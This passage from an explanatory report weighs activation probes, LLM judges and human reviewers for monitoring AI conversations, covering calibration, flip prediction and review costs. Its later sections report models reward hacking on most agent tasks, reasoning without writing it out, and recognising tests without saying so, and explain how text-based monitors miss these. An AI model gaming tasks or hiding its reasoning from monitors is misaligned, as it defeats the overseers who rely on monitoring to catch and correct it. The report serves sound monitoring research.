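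## Reliability and cost beside human review

With savings like these, people can test explanations of a few thousand neurons. But a company that wants to check how its models behave in ordinary use has millions of conversations to cover, so it has to decide how much of the checking people should do. That depends on how consistent each readout is, how often it is right, and what it costs.

### What changes a score

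A fitted probe always gives the same score for the same activation. The score for a given text changes if someone refits the probe, or if the developer updates the model, because the new model computes different activations for that text.

How much refitting matters probably depends on the amount of data. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on three splits of about 23,000 examples, and the results hardly varied between splits. In the Gemini study, too, the random seed mattered less than the design. But the three splits came from one dataset and share its quirks, and the probes fitted on them did much worse on one of two unfamiliar datasets.

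A language model used as a judge can be just as repeatable. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked four small models which of two responses was better, with each model set to always write its most probable token. When they repeated 100 comparisons exactly, no verdicts changed. When they swapped the order of the two responses, between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts changed, depending on the model. Wording also affects the verdicts, as it did with activation oracles.

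People disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. The three experts who rated news summaries agreed much better after their round of corrections, so they must have changed a good many ratings. But that round was meant to fix disagreements, so it doesn't show how consistent their ratings would be if they simply rated the same summaries again. Studies rarely test this, so there is no standard figure for human consistency to compare with a probe's.

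A review team can measure its own consistency by putting 200 old conversations, including plenty of harmful ones, back in the queue a month later without marking them as repeats. At five minutes each, that takes only about 17 hours. If reviewers repeat their earlier answer 90% of the time and their slips are random, each answer has about a 5% chance of being a slip, because 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.9. The test can't detect a mistake that a reviewer makes both times.

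### How sure is the judge?

Reviewers can save time by having a language model judge every item and checking only its uncertain verdicts. This requires a usable estimate of the model's confidence.

Radharapu and colleagues studied language model judges that write out their reasoning and then pick the better of two responses. They fitted a linear probe to the activation at the last token to predict whether the verdict was right, minimizing the Brier score. The labels came from known correct answers for questions about mathematics, code and facts, and from people's preferences for matters of taste.

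The probe was compared with two cheaper or simpler methods: asking the judge how confident it is, and running the judge ten times with some randomness to measure the share of runs that agree with the majority.

The table gives the expected calibration error for two of the judges. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of verdicts sorted by confidence, with more weight given to bins that contain more verdicts. If verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.2. The probes were fitted on data from PPE, a collection of compared responses, and not on the other two datasets.

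| Test set | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, ten runs | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, ten runs | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, known answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

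The probe was best in five of the eight comparisons and worst in both comparisons on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench results to the benchmark being easy. A judge that always claims to be 95% sure has a large calibration error when it is right 70% of the time and none when it is right 95% of the time. The probe learned to give lower confidence scores on harder questions, and its scores stayed too low on easy ones. In a review system, that would mostly waste reviewers' time on correct verdicts.

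The probe needed about a tenth of the compute of the ten-run method, but it saves no compute compared with asking the judge for its confidence, since both need only one run. Radharapu and colleagues also fitted the probe to labels of right and wrong verdicts, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. Adjusting the judge's stated confidence with the same labels might narrow the gap. In the summary study, fitting the judge's own output to the human scale removed most of the probe's lead on fluency.

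Good calibration is also not enough to find the wrong verdicts. A probe that always returned the judge's average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which verdicts to check, because it would rank them all equally. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.58 for Llama 70B and 0.71 for Qwen 32B, compared with 0.58 and 0.69 for stated confidence. For these two judges, the probe's confidence was better calibrated than stated confidence but hardly better at identifying mistakes.

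### Predicting which verdicts flip

Judging every pair in both orders catches the verdicts that depend on order, but it doubles the number of judgements. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which verdicts would flip. They fitted a logistic probe to the activation just before the judge's verdict, and used the swapped run only to create the label. These labels require compute but no human time, which is unusual.

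The baseline in the table combines the judge's stated confidence, the raw scores of its two possible verdicts, the lengths of the responses and the judge's choice. The choice matters because a judge that favours the first response is more likely to reverse its verdict when the order is swapped if it originally picked the first one. The probes used on MT-Bench, a different set of comparisons, were trained only on JudgeBench.

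| Judge | Flips, JudgeBench | AUROC, probe | AUROC, baseline | Flips, MT-Bench | AUROC, probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 38% | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 17% | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 17% | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 19% | 0.734 |

The probe beat the baseline for every judge. When Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same choice, the probe's lead grew to between 0.108 and 0.126, so it wasn't just detecting which choice the judge had made. The probe's transfer to MT-Bench is encouraging, given how badly deception probes transferred.

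A prediction of 0.85 might be good enough to decide which pairs to run again, but 0.62 probably isn't. Shaik and colleagues did not test using predictions this way or measure any savings. They also tested only small judges and left out pairs where any of the four judges didn't follow the required format, which removed 14% of JudgeBench and a quarter of MT-Bench.

Even a perfect flip detector would miss many errors, because judges can be consistently wrong. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the judges were right only 60 to 69% of the time. On pairs where it flipped, their original verdicts were right 47 to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

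### Where the money goes

The very low running cost of a probe is easy to quote, but a developer pays for several other things.

**Labelling.** If a conversation takes five minutes to read, labelling 1,000 takes 83 hours, or 250 if three reviewers read each one. A small number of labels from the data a probe will monitor can improve it considerably. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding 32 such labels raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than a prompted Llama-70B's. Labelling 256 conversations at the same rate takes about 21 hours.

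Harmful examples are hard to find by random sampling. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 256 will contain no harmful ones 97% of the time. Developers therefore have to write harmful examples, simulate them or collect them from past incidents, and these may not resemble the harmful conversations that occur later.

Fitting a linear probe to saved activations takes little compute. Running the probe takes about a millionth of the compute of a language model monitor if the monitored model has already computed the activations. If a second model has to be run to get activations, its compute counts too. Outsiders can't probe a closed model.

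Radharapu and colleagues warn that a probe may need retraining whenever the judge changes. How much work this takes depends on what the labels describe. A label about the text, such as "this sentence is about a sports bat," is still true after an update, so a developer can run the new model on the old sentences and refit the probe in an afternoon. But labels such as "this verdict will flip" and "the model knows the answer" describe the old model, so someone has to collect them again.

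**Checking flags.** This cost recurs for as long as the monitor runs, and it can easily exceed all the others.

### A million conversations

For illustration, suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and a probe has a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 8.6%.

The probe flags 91 of the 100 harmful conversations and misses 9. It also flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 7,000. Reviewers then have about 7,090 conversations to read, of which about one in 78 is harmful. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 590 hours, compared with about 83,000 hours for all one million conversations.

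Nearly all of the work comes from false positives:

hours ≈ conversations × false positive rate × minutes per conversation ÷ 60

Each additional tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate adds about 83 hours of review, so the estimate depends on measuring that rate accurately. If the developer tested the probe on 1,000 harmless conversations and it flagged seven, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3% to 1.4%, and the workload could be anywhere from 240 to 1,200 hours.

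A false negative rate of 8.6% is also optimistic for a probe on unfamiliar data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes caught about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, and a prompted Llama-70B caught about 55%. At the probes' rates, reviewers in this example would spend over 800 hours to find 43 of the 100 harmful conversations.

Suppose a language model reads each flagged conversation first and passes 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones to a human reviewer. In the last row of the table, the probe's threshold is also lower, so the probe misses only 3% of harmful conversations but flags 5% of harmless ones.

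| Arrangement | Read by the language model | Read by people | Hours | Harmful ones that reach people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 100 |
| Probe, then people | 0 | 7,090 | 591 | 91 |
| Probe, language model, people | 7,090 | 432 | 36 | 82 |
| Same, with a lower probe threshold | 50,092 | 2,587 | 216 | 87 |

The language model cuts the human work by 94% but misses nine more harmful conversations. Lowering the probe's threshold catches five of them, but requires 180 more hours and seven times as many calls to the language model.

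This assumes that the language model's mistakes are independent of the probe's. If the probe wrongly flags a harmless conversation, such as a security lesson full of attack code, the language model may well do the same. If the language model passed on 20% of these conversations instead of 5%, the third arrangement would take 124 hours instead of 36.

**Mistakes by reviewers.** The table also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless conversations in the 7,090, they report 350 harmless users along with 87 harmful ones. Four out of five confirmed reports would then be wrong, even though each reviewer is right 95% of the time. Having a second reviewer check the 437 confirmed cases would add only 36 hours and, if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, would leave about 18 wrong reports and 82 right ones. This is a much better use of money than reviewing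 the whole queue twice.

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations won't find the nine that the monitor missed. Spot-checking 1,000 random unflagged conversations would take 83 hours and have less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. To estimate the monitor's false negative rate, a developer has to plant known harmful conversations and count how many it catches.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models cheated on between 50% and 96% of attempts at standard agent tasks. If half of all transcripts contained cheating and the error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of flags would be correct. But the monitor would flag nearly half of all transcripts, so people could read only a sample.

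Goodfire considers human review of AI agents completely infeasible and language model judges too slow and expensive. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in saying so, but its example for human review is convincing. An Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, which would take 40 million hours to review at five minutes each. The case against language model judges is weaker, because they don't have to read everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation and finally a human response.

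### Engels on when to use a probe

Josh Engels, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Gemini probes, wrote in a personal capacity that he thinks a language model is usually the better choice for classification. The results for the larger prompted Gemini models and for Llama-70B mostly support this view when cost is not a concern. A language model can also start classifying with only a prompt and no labelled examples.

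Engels lists four exceptions.

**Efficiency** is the best-supported exception. A probe on the monitored model's own activations takes very little compute and time. Without the probe in the example above, the language model would have to read a million conversations instead of 7,090.

In safety work, a model's output may not be trustworthy on whether it is being deceptive or is aware of being tested, so it makes sense to read its activations. The tools for this are weak so far, as Donnelly and colleagues found for models that are aware of being tested but don't say so.

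**Elicitation.** Sometimes the model has the relevant knowledge, but nobody can find a prompt that elicits it in the desired form. Labelled examples can then specify what the developer wants. Engels suggests Goodfire's hallucination probe as a possible case. The fluency ratings look like another, although a few examples in the prompt might have taught the judges how the experts used the scale.

A model may have the knowledge but state its confidence with poor calibration. Radharapu and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since the probe mainly corrected the confidence values and made only a small difference to the ranking.

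### Reading internals and reviewing flags

Engels's safety exception has become more pressing. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published two articles and a longer report on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how monitoring usually works: one AI agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text that agent writes while planning them. In the report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

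Anthropic's interpretability team gave a similar account the next day in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning is missing from its text, monitors that read text will catch less. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations directly. This argument would hold even if the current methods worked badly, so they still need to be evaluated.

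People still have a role in these plans, mostly after a monitor flags something. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and then triggering automated safeguards or human review. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Human review after a flag works well when the evidence is in the text. For example, a reviewer can read a request for attack code and decide whether the probe was right. But a probe may also flag a conversation because the model's activations represent it as a test, even though neither the answer nor the written reasoning mentions one. The reviewer then finds nothing unusual in the transcript and records a false positive. If the developer refits the probe on the reviewer's verdicts, this trains the probe to ignore cases that reviewers can't detect from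 the text, which are the reason for using a probe.

For flags like these, a reviewer needs evidence other than the transcript. One option is to change the suspected cause and run the model again, as Anthropic's auditors did with the unexpected Russian reply. Each check takes much longer than five minutes, so a developer has time to do this for a few dozen flags but not for 7,090.
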